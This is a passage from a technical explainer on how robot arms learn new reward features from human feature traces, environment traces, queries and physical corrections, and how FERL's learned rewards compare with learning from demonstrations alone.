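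The third row describes the set-up behind FERL's main results. The researchers knew which features depended on position and which on orientation, and gave the network only the relevant part. The finding that four traces are enough for simple features therefore assumes that someone has already chosen the right input.

The last row concerns the hardest of the six features. The network had learned only roughly where the two objects were from 27 coordinates, but when it was given nine, a map of its values also showed the lower ridge between them. Bobu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations, not the method itself, had hidden the finer structure. However, they could leave out exactly the coordinates that didn't matter because they knew the feature's formula in advance, which they wouldn't for a new feature taught by a person.

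The 13-number description did worse than longer ones, so a shorter list is not always better. The inputs should make the intended feature easy to compute and offer few easy substitutes for it. Joint angles make closeness to the laptop hard to compute, because it is a complicated function of seven angles. The 97 numbers include everything the feature needs, but also dozens of other quantities that change with it.

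### Letting the traces choose the inputs

Bobu and colleagues devised a heuristic for cases where nobody has said whether a feature concerns position or orientation. The robot trains one network on the 27 coordinates and another on the nine rotation entries, each for 10 epochs on half of the traces. It then computes FERL's loss for both networks on the other half, keeps the inputs whose network had the lower loss, and trains on all the traces.

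The heuristic picked the right set in about 85 per cent of experiments, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It improved the two features that the network had learned poorly from the 36 inputs, but the results varied more from one set of traces to the next. A wrong choice leaves the network without the information it needs. For example, if the error is 0.1 after a right choice and 0.8 after a wrong one, the average error is about 0.2, but most users get a good feature and about one in seven gets a useless one.

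The test can go wrong because both halves of the data come from the same person moving in the same way. If she turns the gripper a little each time she leads it away from the laptop, the rotation entries alone will put the held-out states in roughly the right order. With four traces, each network also trains on only two.

Even a correct choice between the two sets leaves many substitutes, since the 27 coordinates still include the elbow and the wrist. A feature that needs both kinds of input, such as keeping the spout of a kettle pointed away from the laptop, fits neither set. The robot could in principle test more combinations. If it treats each joint's position, each object's position and the gripper's rotation as a separate group, there are ten groups and 1,023 ways to choose at least one of them. But with so many candidates and so few traces, several wrong combinations would probably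 do well on the held-out half by luck.

Bobu and colleagues call the heuristic a first step. They suggest that future work instead use methods from causal learning, such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for relations that hold across several environments.

### Asking the person what matters

The person usually knows she was thinking of the laptop and not the robot's elbow. The robot can ask her, but it has to use terms she understands, because she can't say whether the fourth entry of a rotation matrix is relevant.

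In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) tested three questions that people can answer about a concept: whether it concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute positions or their positions relative to each other, and whether the objects' size matters. Each answer removes some of the network's inputs. In experiments with simulated answers, these *feature queries* considerably sped up learning for all nine concepts in the study.

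Similar questions would shorten FERL's list quickly. If the person says the gripper's orientation doesn't matter, 27 of the 36 numbers remain. If the rest of the arm doesn't matter either, nine remain, which is the set that worked for the region between two objects. If the laptop is the only object that matters, six remain, and if only the gripper's position relative to the laptop matters, three remain. Nobody has tested this sequence with feature traces, but each step removes substitutes that would otherwise take extra traces to rule out.

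A sentence from the person may contain the answers already. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had a language model read instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" and mark which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Their robot learned rewards from demonstrations, and they compared two ways of using the marks, or *mask*. Hard masking sets every irrelevant number to zero. Soft masking leaves the numbers in place but adds a penalty to the loss:

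L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here m_j is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to number j alone. The penalty grows if changing only an irrelevant number changes the reward r. The network therefore learns to ignore that number unless the data strongly favour using it.

The choice between hard and soft masking matters when the mask is wrong. With perfect masks, both beat a model that received the instruction but no mask. With masks from the language model, hard masking did poorly, probably because it deleted numbers that the reward depends on. Soft masking still beat the model without a mask, which needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

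Hwang and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the masks for preferences about a single object. For clear instructions, the language model kept every relevant number, and 79 per cent of the numbers it kept were relevant. For vague ones, such as "Stay away" without an object, it lost about 9 per cent of the relevant numbers, and only 53 per cent of those it kept were relevant. Having a language model first infer the missing object from the demonstration raised that share to 71 per cent, but the mask then lost about 12 per cent of the relevant numbers. In a test on a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, soft masking with the language model's masks reduced the gap between the robot's motions and the best available ones by 45 per cent compared with the model without a mask.

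FERL could use the same penalty by replacing the reward r with the feature φ and adding the penalty to the losses for ordered and equivalence pairs. If the person says that only the gripper and the laptop matter, training would shift the wrist's coordinates at random and penalise any resulting change in the feature. This would remove the wrist substitute without extra traces. This is inferred from the method; Hwang and colleagues did not try it.

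Collecting more data of the same kind would not achieve this. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a method for robots that learn to imitate people from camera images. It argues that if the observations contain misleading correlations, the robot will learn the wrong features however many demonstrations a person gives. People put markers on the relevant objects and mention those objects in words while they demonstrate. The software later edits the markers out of the images, so the robot doesn't need them when it works alone.

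If the laptop never moves during the traces, the network can learn a fixed spot on the table instead of the laptop's position, even when the person answers every question correctly. Using coordinates relative to the laptop prevents this if the person has named it. Otherwise, the objects have to move so that the data show which one matters.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues introduced environment traces for this purpose. The robot repeats the same motion while the person edits the scene until she finds the motion acceptable. For the laptop feature, she starts with the laptop under the arm's path and moves it out of the way. The gripper, the wrist, the elbow and the length of the path stay the same throughout, so none of them can be the reason the situation improved. She does this in a headset with a virtual robot, where she can also swap an empty cup for a full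 one.

Robot traces are still needed for features of the motion itself, such as posture or speed, which can't be learned from environment traces. A single environment trace can also be ambiguous. A laptop that moves away from the arm may also move away from a cup, so the laptop's distance from the cup could explain the change equally well. As with robot traces, the person therefore has to vary whatever shouldn't affect the feature.

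The method, called FERRET, also replaces FERL's single list of coordinates. Its *relational model* describes each object separately by its relation to the gripper. The description contains:

- the gripper's position relative to the object, its distance from the object's centre, and its distance from the edge of the object's footprint, with a sign that shows whether it is inside or outside;
- the object's type, such as laptop, cup or vase, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot;
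- the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying.

One small network g gives each description r_o a score, and the model combines the scores of all the objects o:

φ(s) = softplus(τ log Σ_o exp(g(r_o)/τ)), with τ = 0.5

A final step rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The sum inside the softplus acts as a smooth maximum. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores 0, the smooth maximum is 2.01, so the cup has little effect. The formula works for any number of objects, in any order. Since the positions are relative, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the right has the same effect as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the left. Robot traces and environment traces can therefore train the same function.

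The *graph model* has to work out most of these relations itself. It represents the scene as a network of points, with one for the gripper, one for each object's centre and eight for each object's corners, so a scene with a laptop and a cup has 19 points. The links between points contain their relative positions and distances. In each round of calculation, the points pass information along the links, and after the last round the model reads the feature from the gripper's point. Because objects are also linked to each other, the graph model can represent an open cup standing next to a laptop, which the relational model can't.

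Ngui and colleagues tested two versions. *Graph* scales all relative positions by the same factor and runs two rounds, so objects can affect each other before the result reaches the gripper's point. Its signal is strong, but large or distant objects can dominate. *SoftGraph* divides each relative position by a constant plus the distance, which keeps every value below one, and runs a single round. It is less likely to use a big object such as the table as a stand-in for absolute position, but its signal is weaker.

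The researchers compared these models with FERL's network in three scenarios. In the first, the robot had to avoid a laptop that stood alone. In the second, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. In the third, the laptop needed protection only while the robot carried an open cup.

| Scenario and traces | FERL's network | Relational model | Graph and SoftGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone, robot traces | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned it, but Graph needed more traces |
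| Laptop alone, environment traces | Found only small areas of higher values over the laptop | Learned the same feature as from robot traces | Learned too wide an area |
| Laptop beside a cup, robot traces | High values where both objects had started | High values where both objects had started | High values where both objects had started |
| Laptop beside a cup, environment traces | Did not connect the feature with the laptop | Came close to the intended feature | Learned too wide an area |
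| Open or closed cup, robot traces | Learned the same feature for both cups | Less accurate for the closed cup than the graph models | Almost no error for the closed cup |

The rows for the laptop beside a cup are the most informative. When trained on robot traces, the relational model couldn't single out the laptop, even though it received each object's type and exact distance from the gripper, because the gripper had always moved away from both objects at once. FERL's network failed even with environment traces. The learned feature was close to the intended one only when the traces separated the two objects and the inputs made the difference easy to express.

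In the third scenario, Ngui and colleagues recorded "no preference" traces with the closed cup. For these traces, they changed the loss so that it pushes all the values in a trace together instead of apart. This teaches the network that the feature should stay constant along the trace, but not which constant it should be. A constant above zero wouldn't affect the choice between two paths with the same number of states, but if the planner could also choose the number of states, it would favour shorter motions for no good reason. The graph models avoided this problem because their values for the closed cup were close to the intended zero.

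Much of the relational model's success comes from its hand-designed inputs. The researchers specified the types and attributes themselves, and the distance to an object's footprint nearly determines a feature such as staying clear of a laptop. The graph models received less of this help, and a robot using them would make unnecessary detours. The results come from five random seeds and the researchers' own traces. There was no user study, so it is also unknown whether people would think of moving the laptop when the arm is what bothers them.

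For someone teaching a real arm, the easiest lesson to apply is to use relative positions. The robot can subtract the laptop's coordinates from the gripper's before training, and the person can move the laptop away from nearby objects between ordinary robot traces. This combination might have been enough for the laptop beside the cup, but the experiment didn't include it.

The robot could also suggest where to place objects. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that asks people to compare two motions and designs an imaginary scene for each question. It samples several sets of reward weights the person might have, plans a motion for each, and searches for the arrangement of objects that would make the person's answer most informative. In a tabletop task and a delivery task, it learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods. CRED only learns weights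 for features the robot already has. A robot collecting feature traces could similarly request a scene with the cup and laptop far apart, but this too is untested.

### From object positions to camera data

All these methods assume that the robot has the laptop's position. FERL's experiments supplied the object positions directly. A robot with a depth camera instead receives a *point cloud*, a large set of points on the surfaces visible to the camera. The cloud changes with the viewpoint and has gaps where one object hides another. Learning a feature directly from such data would take far more examples than a person can give.

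The 2021 work on perceptual concepts gets round this with a simulator, which knows the exact position of every object. A *concept* here is a feature with values between 0 and 1 that describes objects, such as whether one is near another. The method, perceptual concept bootstrapping (PCB), has four steps:

1. The person labels simulated scenes with 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't.
2. A small network learns the concept from these labels. Its inputs are the objects' positions, orientations and bounding boxes.
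3. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them all.
4. A larger network learns to predict these labels from the point clouds of the same scenes. The real robot uses only this larger network.

Bobu and colleagues tested PCB on nine concepts. Each describes a moving object, usually relative to a fixed one called the anchor.

| Concept | What determines its value |
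|---|---|
| Above | Angle between the vertical and the line connecting the objects |
| Above, by bounding box | Overlap of the two bounding boxes seen from overhead |
| Near | Distance between the objects, up to 30 centimetres |
| Upright | Angle between the moving object's own upward axis and the vertical |
| Aligned horizontally | Angle between the objects' horizontal axes |
| Aligned vertically | Angle between the objects' upward axes |
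| Forward | Angle between the anchor's forward axis and the line connecting the objects |
| Front | The same angle, with a cut-off at 45 degrees |
| Top | Angle between the anchor's own upward axis and the line connecting the objects |

Besides the feature queries described earlier, the robot can ask for examples in two ways. In a *demonstration query*, the person arranges the objects and labels the result. In a *label query*, the robot arranges them and she only gives the label. An expert needed ten minutes for 100 demonstration queries but two minutes for 100 label queries.

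Random scenes make poor label queries for most concepts, because two objects in random places are rarely above or in front of each other. Seven of the nine concepts had on average only 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones. The researchers therefore tried other ways of choosing scenes. *Confusion* picks a scene that the current network scores near 0.5. *Confrand* switches at random between confusion and random scenes. *Augment* slightly changes an earlier example of the rarer label. Combining confrand with augment worked best overall.

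With these queries, PCB classified at least 80 per cent of test scenes correctly for most concepts after 500 labels, or about ten minutes of an expert's time. Half of the test scenes were positive, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The baseline, which learned from point clouds and the person's labels alone, eventually reached about 70 per cent for "near" and the two versions of "above". It did no better than guessing for the other six concepts, which depend on the objects' shape and orientation. With demonstration queries, PCB needed only about 200 examples to reach 80 per cent, but these would take the expert 20 minutes.

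A formula supplied the labels in all these experiments. Accuracy held up when the researchers flipped between 1 and 10 per cent of the labels at random, but dropped sharply at 25 per cent. Bobu and colleagues caution that people's mistakes may not be random. On a real arm, the learned concepts produced good positions for objects the robot had never seen, though the arm sometimes made the objects collide because the search for a position ignored collisions.

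PCB uses labels rather than traces, but its last two steps only require a small network that gives each simulated scene a value. A network trained on feature traces could do this and turn the laptop feature into one that works from camera data. The larger network would also learn the small network's mistakes. For example, if the small network had learned the wrist's position instead of the gripper's, all 80,000 labels would contain that error.

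## Adding the learned feature to the reward

The network now gives every state a value for closeness to the laptop, but the robot's plans don't depend on it yet. The robot still has to learn whether closeness is good or bad and how much it matters compared with height. It can learn both from the person's original push. Someone should check the feature first, because a wrong one can make the reward worse.

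### Accepting or rejecting the feature

Bobu and colleagues suggest three ways to decide whether to keep a new feature. The robot could show the person a picture of the feature, demonstrate motions that it leads to, or recompute the confidence β with the feature included. They list these ideas as future work and did not test them.

To show the person what it has learned, the robot samples states from its whole reach, computes the feature's value in each one, and plots them as points coloured by value. A good laptop feature appears as a column of high values above the laptop that fades out at the same distance on every side and at every height. The person should reject the feature if the column is beside the laptop, or if a second area of high values appears where nobody recorded a trace.

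Some errors in a learned feature don't show up in the flat maps in the FERL papers, which plot the average value at each place. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper at one point in many postures, so a feature that depends partly on the elbow can look right on average. Plotting the highest and lowest values at each place would reveal this dependence.

The robot needs a weight for the feature before it can show the person any motions. It can get one by running the weight update on a copy of its reward, then plan a few motions in simulation. The laptop should be somewhere new in at least one of them, because a feature tied to a fixed spot on the table would look fine in the original scene. Motions are easier to judge than coloured points, but they don't show what went wrong. For example, if the cup passes too close to the laptop, the feature may be too narrow or its weight may be too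 small.

The third check uses the original push. In the earlier example, that push had a squared size of 16, and not pushing at all would have left height and tilt the same, so β was 0.0625. Now the smallest equivalent push must also produce the same drop in the laptop total. If its squared size is 14, β rises to 0.5 and the enlarged feature set explains the push.

If β stays below the threshold, something is still wrong, though the cause may be a clumsy push or a second missing feature. A high β is weaker evidence that the learned feature is right, because adding any feature can't lower β. Each feature puts another condition on the equivalent push, so the smallest such push can't shrink. A feature that measured how far left the gripper is would probably pass too, because a sideways push changes it efficiently. The person would notice that mistake in the picture.

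Rejecting a feature at this stage wastes only the time spent on the traces, since the reward hasn't changed. But the robot shouldn't then use its old features to interpret the push, because they couldn't explain it.

### Reusing the push

Once the feature has passed, the online version of FERL continues as follows:

1. Append the feature to the list with a weight of 0. Every trajectory keeps its old reward for the moment.
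2. Return the arm to the last configuration recorded before the lesson, since the person has moved it while recording traces.
3. Retrieve the push. The robot recorded the arm's deviation until the person let go. It used only the first reading to compute β, but it uses the whole sequence for the weight update.
4. Bend the planned trajectory τ into τ_H, the trajectory that the push suggests.
5. Compare the feature totals of the two trajectories, now including the laptop total, and update the weight of the feature that changed most.
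6. Plan a new trajectory with the new weights and carry on with the task.

The formula for step 4 is

τ_H = τ + μA⁻¹ũ

Here ũ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros elsewhere, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the trajectory. The matrix A defines how to measure the difference between two trajectories, which determines the shape of the bend. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of learning from a push.

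If A treated every state separately, only the state the person touched would move, leaving a spike in the path. Losey and colleagues chose an A that links each state to the ones before and after it by comparing velocities. Suppose a path has five states between its fixed ends, and a push moves the middle one by 15 centimetres. The five states then move by 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 centimetres. FERL compares accelerations instead, which rounds off the corner at the middle state.

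Losey and colleagues compared a robot that follows the bent path and skips the remaining steps with one that also learns from each bend. In their simulation, a point-shaped robot carried coffee over a laptop. Bending alone produced local changes that added up slowly. The robot that also learned avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, and it needed fewer corrections and less effort from the simulated person overall.

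Ten participants also tried the update on a real arm. The baseline robot gave way to a push like a spring and then returned to its old path. In one of the three tasks, the arm carried a cup over a laptop. The robot already had a laptop feature but started with the wrong weight for it, much like FERL's robot after the lesson. Across the tasks, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned, and its motions came closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for each). They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one remarked that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

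Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from start to goal, even if the arm is already halfway. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push, so the person couldn't feel where the robot planned to go or tell whether another push was needed.

If the person doesn't push again, the robot keeps its new weights. This relies on assumptions that *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) identifies in earlier work on corrections, namely that people step in only when the robot's objective differs significantly from theirs and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. But someone who is tired of pushing may accept a mediocre path.

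### The update in numbers

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with weights as costs, so that the planner looks for the lowest total. Suppose the height and laptop features both run from 0 to 1, the height weight is 1, and the path has 20 states. The push bends the path away from the laptop and accidentally lifts the arm a little. For costs, the update rule is

θ_new = θ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

With a step size α of 0.5, the laptop weight becomes 0 − 0.5 × (1.0 − 6.0) = 2.5.

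| Path | Height total | Laptop total | Cost before the update | Cost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Bent path | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

Before the update, the robot chose its own plan because that plan's cost was slightly lower than the bent path's. Now the bent path has a much lower cost. The planner may find an even better path, such as one with totals of 4.6 and 0.4 and a cost of 5.6. The robot would then stay farther from the laptop than the person pushed it.

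Without the laptop feature, the same push would have reduced the height weight to 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so the robot would only have learned, wrongly, that height matters less. It would still cross the laptop, because the planned path would have a cost of 3.6 and the bent path a cost of 3.78.

The push determines the direction of the change in the laptop weight much more reliably than its size. Any laptop weight above 0.04 makes the robot prefer the bent path to the planned one, but the weight of 2.5 depends partly on the step size, which the designer chose. Suppose a third path avoids the laptop completely but has a height total of 6.0. At a laptop weight of 2.5, the robot prefers this path because its weighted total is 6.0, lower than the bent path's 6.7. With a step size of 0.1, the laptop weight would be 0.5 and the bent path's total would be only 4.7, so the robot would choose the bent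 path even though it passes somewhat close to the laptop. If the person disagrees with this trade-off, she has to push again.

The weight also comes from one particular task and may not suit another. Carrying coffee over a laptop is dangerous, for example, but carrying a dry sponge over it isn't. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), an article about the same line of work, lists as an open question how and when to generalise learned objectives to new tasks.

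### Why the features need a common scale

The robot rescales each learned feature so that its weight shows its relative importance. The scale also affects what the robot learns from a push. Suppose the robot used the laptop feature in metres, with a maximum of 0.3. The totals in the example would be 1.8 and 0.3, and the update would set the weight to 0.75. The laptop would then add only 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 to the cost of the planned path, instead of 15. Shrinking the feature to 30 per cent of its size shrinks its influence to 9 per cent, because the scale affects both the weight update and the cost calculation.

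The designer's features need the same scaling as the learned one. If height were measured in centimetres, a slight lift could change the height total more than the whole detour changes the laptop total, and the robot would update the wrong weight.

### Where good and bad come in

A feature trace orders states from high to low feature values, but it doesn't show which the person prefers. Someone who wants her coffee brought to her while she works at the laptop would record the same traces for closeness as someone who wants it kept away from the laptop. The new feature's weight therefore starts at 0, and the person's push determines its sign. If the first person pushes the cup towards the laptop and the laptop feature's total rises from 1.0 to 6.0, the update sets the cost weight to −2.5, and the planner favours paths near the laptop.

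For the same reason, misunderstanding the instructions and recording every trace backwards does little harm. The network then learns roughly one minus the closeness. Over 20 states, the totals of the planned and bent paths become 14 and 19, and the update gives the feature a weight of −2.5. The bent path is still ahead by 12.5 on this feature, as before. This works only if all paths have the same number of states, because the reversed feature rewards every additional state far from the laptop. Reversing only some of the traces would give the network contradictory data.

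Both the 2021 paper by Bobu and colleagues and the longer 2022 version define θ as the weights of a reward but subtract in the update. The update should add for a reward, as it does in Losey and colleagues' work, and subtract for a cost. FERL's experiments are consistent with θ weighting a cost, since the ground truth gives closeness to the laptop a weight of +10 although the robot is supposed to avoid it. If the robot maximises a reward but learns with the subtracting update, it will carry coffee towards the laptop.

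This mistake is easy to detect because an update with the correct sign always improves the bent path's score relative to the planned path's. In the example, the bent path's score was 0.2 worse than the planned path's before the update and 12.3 better afterwards.

### One weight for each push

If the robot had updated both weights in the example, the height weight would have dropped to 0.9 because of an accidental lift. FERL avoids this by updating only the weight of the feature whose total changed most. The laptop total fell by 5.0 and the height total rose by 0.2, so only the laptop weight changes.

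The rule comes from *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, a 2018 conference paper by Bajcsy and others. Losey and colleagues give the full derivation. They assume that the person wants to change a single weight, i. An ideal push would then change the feature totals in the same direction as replanning with a slightly different weight i. If J_i is that direction and ΔΦ is the change the push actually caused, the probability that she meant feature i is

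P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

if all features are equally likely beforehand. Computing J_i is difficult in real time, so the researchers assume that changing weight i mainly changes feature i. The most probable feature is then simply the one that changed most.

The first test of the rule used a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards her own body. She had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one. With perfect pushes, the two versions behaved identically.

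Twelve people then corrected a real arm that carried a cup to a table. The arm's reward had features for the length of the path, the distance to the table and the angle of the cup. In one task, only the weight on distance to the table was wrong, while in the other, the weight on the cup's angle was wrong as well. Every participant did both tasks with both versions of the robot. The researchers showed them the desired motion beforehand and told them how each version learned, but not how to push the arm.

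When two weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended up with a better cup angle but a worse distance to the table (p < 0.001 for the table). In both tasks, it changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. The two versions did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or overall in how good the motions were during the task.

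The situation of the person with the coffee is more like the first task, where the rule did less well. Her robot's old weights may be fine, and only the laptop weight needs to change. The study gives good reason to expect the rule to protect the old weights, but less reason to expect it to set the new one accurately. The table result may have been poor because the robot learned nothing about the table whenever a clumsy push changed the cup angle more than the height.

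Bobu and colleagues expect the new feature to be the one that changed most after a lesson. That requires the feature to be accurate where the person pushed. If the network learned almost the same value on both sides of the bend, the height total may change more, and the robot will learn the same wrong lesson as before. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes this problem in a robot that attributes the correction to some other feature because its laptop feature doesn't generalise to the current scene. To guard against this, the robot could check which total changed most before it updates anything. If it isn't the new feature's total, the robot should ask for more traces near the push.

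Updating only one weight per push also means that a person who wants to change two things has to push at least twice. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues for learning from such pushes together instead of treating each one as independent. Someone who pushes the cup away from the laptop may tip it and then straighten it with a second push. From the first push alone, the robot could infer that she wanted the cup tipped, but the two pushes together show that she didn't.

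### Building a reward from nothing

In the offline version of FERL, the robot starts without any features. A designer might use it before delivering the robot, or an owner might use it to reset the reward for her own home. The person teaches every feature in turn with feature traces, and only then demonstrates the whole task a few times. The demonstrations set all the weights at once through maximum entropy IRL, with the learned features in place of hand-written ones. Bobu and colleagues start with random weights and run 50 rounds with a step size of 1. In each round, the robot plans one path between the start and goal of every demonstration, then updates its weights. For costs, the update is

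θ_new = θ − α(mean Φ of demonstrations − mean Φ of planned paths)

Suppose the current weights for height and laptop are 1.0 and 0.5. The planned path has totals of 4.0 and 3.0, but the person demonstrated a path with 5.0 and 1.0. She evidently accepts more height to stay farther from the laptop. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.9 and 0.7. The next plan will tend to pass higher and farther from the laptop. The weights settle when the plans have the same average totals as the demonstrations.

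Matching the totals is enough because the reward is a weighted sum of them. If two sets of paths have the same average totals, they have the same average reward under any weights, including the person's own. The robot's plans are then as good as her demonstrations by her own standard, even if the robot hasn't found her exact weights. The argument fails if she cares about something that none of the features measure, or if her preferences aren't a weighted sum of the features. Bobu and colleagues note that their method would also work with a non-linear reward, but they use a linear one so that there are few weights to learn.

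The experiments used one demonstration for a reward with one feature, two for two features and three for three. A few demonstrations can be enough because the robot only has to learn one weight per feature, but they have to involve a trade-off between features. If the demonstrations and the planned paths all stay far from the laptop, the laptop feature totals zero on every path and its weight keeps its random starting value. The person should therefore include a task where the shortest or lowest route crosses the laptop.

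Instead of pushing the robot, the person can stop it in the middle of a task and demonstrate the rest. The online update then uses her demonstration in place of the bent path it would get from a push. Bobu and colleagues add that any method that learns a reward over features, including methods that ask people to compare two motions, can use the features FERL has learned.

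## Testing the new reward against learning from demonstrations alone

The robot now plans with a reward that includes closeness to the laptop. The last step is to test that reward on states and motions the traces didn't cover. Bobu and colleagues did this by comparing FERL with ME-IRL, the baseline that learns a whole reward from demonstrations with a neural network. They could measure exactly how good each learned reward was because they had written the true reward themselves.

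### Three measures and what each can miss

The *reward error* is the mean squared difference between the learned reward and the true one over 10,000 random states. The researchers first rescale the learned reward to between 0 and 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which path is best, at least among paths with the same number of states.

Rescaling can itself create errors. Suppose the true cost is height plus closeness to the laptop, each between 0 and 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A robot that ignores the laptop learns a cost that ranges from 0 to 1. In a state far from the laptop with a height of 0.8, both costs are 0.8. After both are rescaled to range from 0 to 1, the true cost is 0.4 and the learned cost is still 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.16 even though the robot had learned the correct cost for that state. A single extreme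 output causes similar errors. The average also weights all states equally, including those that no sensible path would pass through.

The *reward ratio* instead measures how good the planned motions are. For each of 100 random pairs of start and goal, the planner finds one path using the learned reward and another using the true reward. The ratio is the true reward of the first path divided by the true reward of the second. All the rewards in this test are negative, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and a larger one is worse.

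The ratio leaves out mistakes that don't affect the robot's choices, but it depends heavily on which tasks are tested. If the direct route crosses the laptop in only 10 of 100 tasks, a robot that ignores the laptop could triple the cost in those 10 and still have an average ratio of 1.2. Ratios also exaggerate differences between small costs. A cost of 0.4 instead of 0.1 gives a ratio of 4, while a cost of 26 instead of 20 gives only 1.3. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* uses *regret*, the true reward of the best path minus that of the robot's path. The regret in these two cases is 0.3 and 6.

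For the *likelihood*, the researchers instead plan 100 paths with the true reward and use the noisily rational model to calculate how probable these paths are under the learned reward. They approximate the model's integral with 100 sampled trajectories for each start and goal. They fit β separately for each learned reward, so that a reward doesn't get a low likelihood merely because its values are small.

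This measure can reveal a mistake in the learned reward only if the sample includes a path that the reward scores wrongly. Suppose the learned reward rates a good path 2 higher than each of three alternatives. At β = 1, the good path has a probability of 71 per cent. If the sample also includes a bad path that the learned reward rates 3 higher than the good one, the probability drops to 5 per cent. The researchers produced their samples by optimising randomly weighted sums of features. They acknowledge that this method has no theoretical justification but say it works well in practice. A neural network may favour a strange path that optimising such sums would not produce, and the likelihood would then be misleadingly high.

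### One missing feature

In the online experiment, a real JACO arm knew two of three features and had to learn the third. The true weights were 0 for the cup's angle and 10 for each of the other two features, so the robot also had to learn that the angle didn't matter. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop in one task, height above the table in another, and closeness to a person in the last.

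FERL received up to ten traces, plus pushes to set the weights. ME-IRL received up to ten demonstrations, which averaged 61 states each, compared with 31 per trace. The 2021 paper by Bobu and colleagues gives 39 states per trace for the same results, but ME-IRL had more data either way. ME-IRL was also given the two existing features. Its network reduced the 27 coordinates to one number, and a final layer combined that number with the known feature values.

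Bobu and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations for each task, with varied starts and goals, and tried to make them informative. When the laptop feature was missing, some demonstrations began close to the table and only had to go around the laptop. Others stayed far from the laptop, so that only height mattered, and the rest involved both. For closeness to a person, some demonstrations made a small detour at the person's side and others made a larger one in front.

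FERL had a lower reward error than ME-IRL at every amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Its error kept falling with more traces, while ME-IRL's showed no such trend. ME-IRL's results also depended more on which demonstrations it received (F(1, 4) = 12.1, p = 0.025, at ten demonstrations), which suggests that its network fitted them too closely. On maps of the learned rewards, FERL came close to the true reward for the laptop and the table, and recovered most of its structure for the person. ME-IRL found roughly where the laptop or the person was, but surrounded the spot with a broad area of low reward and didn't learn the right trade-off with the other feature.

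FERL also led to better paths. With ten traces or demonstrations, its reward ratios were closer to 1 (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). Likelihood was better with FERL too, though the researchers report no significance test for it.

The F-values imply that the choice of method accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in reward error but only 2.5 per cent of the variation in reward ratio, after setting aside differences between tasks and amounts of data. This is partly because some pairs of start and goal are much harder than others, which adds variation unrelated to the method. But the reward error also suits FERL particularly well. The 10,000 random states include many that a good demonstration avoids, such as those right above the laptop, and traces start in exactly those states. Some of ME-IRL's mistakes there never affect a planned path.

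The researchers then replaced the expert's traces with traces the 12 study participants had recorded in the simulator, while ME-IRL kept its expert demonstrations from the real arm. FERL still had a clearly lower reward error (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for ordinary users, but the pushes that set the weights still came from experts, because pushing would have been very difficult in the simulator. The researchers also didn't report reward ratios for these rewards, so we don't know how much the participants' features would have improved the robot's motion.

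### A reward built from scratch

In the offline experiment, the true reward gave equal weight to one, two or three features, and the person had to teach all of them. ME-IRL received only the 27 coordinates, since there were no known features to give it. The table shows the largest amount of data in each task. The numbers of states are calculated from averages of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace.

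| Features in the true reward | Data for FERL | Data for ME-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (374 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| Height and laptop | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (748 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| Height, laptop and person | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

Bobu and colleagues left out the smallest case, one trace per feature against one demonstration, because FERL would have had more data than ME-IRL.

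Across the three tasks, FERL again had a lower reward error than ME-IRL (F(1, 535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). But when the reward depended only on height, ME-IRL also learned a good reward with enough demonstrations, and its paths were as good as FERL's. Height is a single coordinate, so a network can learn it without feature traces. With two or three features, ME-IRL again learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but not how to balance the features. The two methods had similar likelihood results with one feature, and FERL had better results with two or three.

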